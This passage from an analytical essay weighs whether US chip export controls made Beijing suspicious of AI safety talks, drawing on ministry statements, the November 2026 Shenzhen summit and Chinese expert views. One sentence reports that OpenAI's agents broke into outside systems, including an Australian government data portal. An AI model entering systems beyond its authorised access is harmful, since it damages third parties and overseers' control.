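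China's foreign and commerce ministries responded on 17 November. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, a Chinese term for applying American law to companies in other countries. He accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries without justification, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to the English version in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It also said it hoped to return to "consultation and cooperation".

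Neither published statement mentions AI safety or the AI dialogue, which the two governments had planned for ten days later. The statements were a good opportunity to argue that a country that cuts off computing power can't be sincere about shared risks, but the ministries instead repeated an older charge, that Washington overstretches the concept of national security. China had made that charge in its 2021 paper on military AI, before the country-wide controls existed.

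Xi then met Trump at the airport on 18 November, breaking with nearly five decades of precedent, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The Chinese readout of their talks the next day included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Xi asked for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which drew on Xinhua.

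The talks produced little on AI. Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance.

The Shenzhen meeting is hard to reconcile with the idea that each tightening makes Beijing more suspicious of safety cooperation. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the new rule, were among those beside Trump. So Bessent was leading the American side of the AI dialogue while his department worked on chip restrictions. That gave Chinese officials a strong example if they wanted to argue that safety talks and containment were one policy.

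Bessent then gave them more material. On 20 November he told CNBC "We must stay ahead" in the AI race and called Chinese models dangerous, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times report. He added that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

The ministries may have held back for tactical reasons, since a host government doesn't usually accuse its guest of running a fraudulent dialogue the day before he lands. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought that Beijing saw the new rule as the product of divisions inside the administration and wanted to keep Trump on its side. He Weiwen, of a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that Washington should take concrete steps to deal with the friction it had introduced. If officials were deliberately keeping quiet, their silence doesn't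 show what they believed.

### Did the AI dialogue take place?

UDN reported that the second session of the dialogue was due on 27 November and that the two teams worked on the agenda and participant list online and in person. There seems to be no public report that the session took place or that either side called it off. Xinhua gave the September session one sentence, so it is quite possible that the second was held or postponed without publicity.

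Other talks continued after the new rule. American and Chinese officials met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November to discuss farm trade, in the first meeting of a working group under the new Board of Trade, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). China had also suspended some of its limits on mineral exports to the United States, and analysts were watching whether it would let a suspension lapse at the end of November. It extended the suspension of some of these limits to January, according to Sky News Arabia, which cites the Financial Times. So by early December Beijing had not retaliated in the way that would have hurt Washington most.

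Beijing's language still became harsher. On 30 November the US government warned American companies about the risks of new Chinese laws. MOFCOM replied the next day with a long list of grievances, including the November rule, which it described as an attempt to "suppress China's artificial intelligence development", in the translation in Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The Chinese text, which the Hong Kong news site HK01 published, uses 打壓, the verb China used in its 2024 protest in Geneva. The ministry also complained about American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups.

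This statement is about as close as a ministry has come to calling the chip controls containment, because it alleges a purpose as well as an effect. But it was again about an export rule, not a safety proposal. The same spokesperson urged Washington to build the "constructive" relationship the two presidents had discussed in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

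### Did pressure make Beijing readier to talk?

Some Americans believe the opposite of the controls explanation, that American strength made China willing to negotiate. Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in guardrails because of the American lead.

The timing gives this some support. China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the controls tightened in October 2023, attended the Geneva talks seven months later, and promised more cooperation on AI three days after the rule of November 2026. Garcia Herrero thought that Beijing needed to "stop this spiral of additional export controls" and that Xi's team would have to negotiate night and day with the friendlier parts of the administration. On her account, pressure helps explain the welcome at the airport.

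But the governments had arranged all three meetings before the controls tightened or for other reasons. Britain was already planning its summit, Xi and Biden had agreed on the Geneva talks in person, and Shenzhen was hosting a regional meeting that Trump would have attended anyway. Xi's request to keep AI under human control repeats his 2023 Initiative. If pressure had forced a concession, China would probably have said something new.

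Pressure has also driven China away from talks, as it did twice over Taiwan, but chip controls don't seem to provoke Beijing in the same way.

Bessent's claim is about the American lead, and a lead could make China want guardrails without any threat. A country whose rival has stronger models has good reason to want a warning when one of them escapes control. OpenAI's agents had already broken into outside systems, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that if something similar happened between the two countries, it was unclear how either would assure the other that it wasn't a deliberate attack. Beijing would want a way to settle that question even if there were no chip controls.

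Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him "more leeway" to approve the talks. If so, the lead changed Washington's willingness to talk more than Beijing's. Trump has justified his reluctance about guardrails by the need to stay ahead, which suggests that a narrower lead might make him harder to persuade.

### What Chinese officials and experts think in private

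Interviews and track-two meetings could in principle show whether Chinese officials believe that American safety proposals are a form of containment or only say so as a tactic. In a track-two meeting, people outside government discuss official problems without committing their governments. But participants usually agree not to quote one another, so the published results are mostly joint statements. There seems to be no published study in which Chinese officials say privately what they believe about the proposals.

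In March 2024, 17 months after the chip controls took effect, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a joint statement proposing red lines, for example that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The Chinese scientists who signed evidently didn't regard such limits as an American attempt at containment, though scientists who accept an invitation like that are probably more sympathetic to them than most.

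Someone on the Chinese negotiating side said there had been too little time in September to settle the details, according to Yuyuan Tantian, an account with ties to the state broadcaster. This remark is the nearest thing to a private official view. It sounds like a complaint from someone who wanted the talks to work, but the account chose to publish it, so it may not reflect what officials think in private.

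Experts who speak on the record are more pessimistic about the United States than about safety talks. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not change America's choice to compete with China, adding, "We need not harbour excessive illusions". He was talking about the whole relationship, but someone with that view of Washington could easily attend safety talks and expect little from them, which is roughly how Beijing has behaved.

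Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, opposed a slowdown for a reason unrelated to America. At a forum in Hong Kong, he said that development comes first and that fears should not lead to limits that hold AI back. He wanted limits only on systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals, according to the Russian news site Sia.ru, citing the South China Morning Post. The quotation was relayed several times and translated twice, so its exact wording is uncertain. But if a senior adviser rejects a slowdown on its merits, Beijing would probably have refused Amodei's plan even without chip controls, and the containment charge may sometimes describe a disagreement that would exist anyway.

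### How much confidence each explanation deserves

The controls very likely made Chinese complaints about American technology policy sharper and more specific. There is much less reason to think that they created the suspicion of safety proposals. Chinese ministries have kept the two subjects separate both when the controls were partly eased and when they were severely tightened, and have continued to accept safety proposals that don't involve chips.

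The older doctrine is the most likely source of the vocabulary. Officials used parts of it before October 2022 and repeated the same phrases in November 2026. But because the doctrine is always available, it can't explain why Global Times attacked one proposal in September and China's ministries accepted another two weeks later.

American declarations probably explain the timing of the newspapers' editorials better than anything else. The editorial on Amodei came a day after he published his wish for a wider lead, and its writers barely had to interpret him. The declarations don't explain the ministries' behavior, because the ministries heard similar things from Bessent several times and kept talking to him.

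Bargaining is the weakest of the four explanations as a main cause. Beijing left the H200s unsold, and in public it has neither offered safety cooperation in exchange for chips nor threatened to withdraw it over them. Bargaining may still affect how loudly officials complain before a summit. Any trade would most likely happen in private, so the lack of public evidence counts for less here than for the other three.

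Public statements can't establish Beijing's motive, because a spokesperson who sincerely believes that America wants to contain China would use the same approved phrases as one seeking concessions. The officials who run the AI dialogue may also disagree with the editors of Global Times or with each other. There are also few cases to compare, with one major easing in 2026, which China hardly used, and one major tightening, which came three days before a summit that both leaders wanted to go well.
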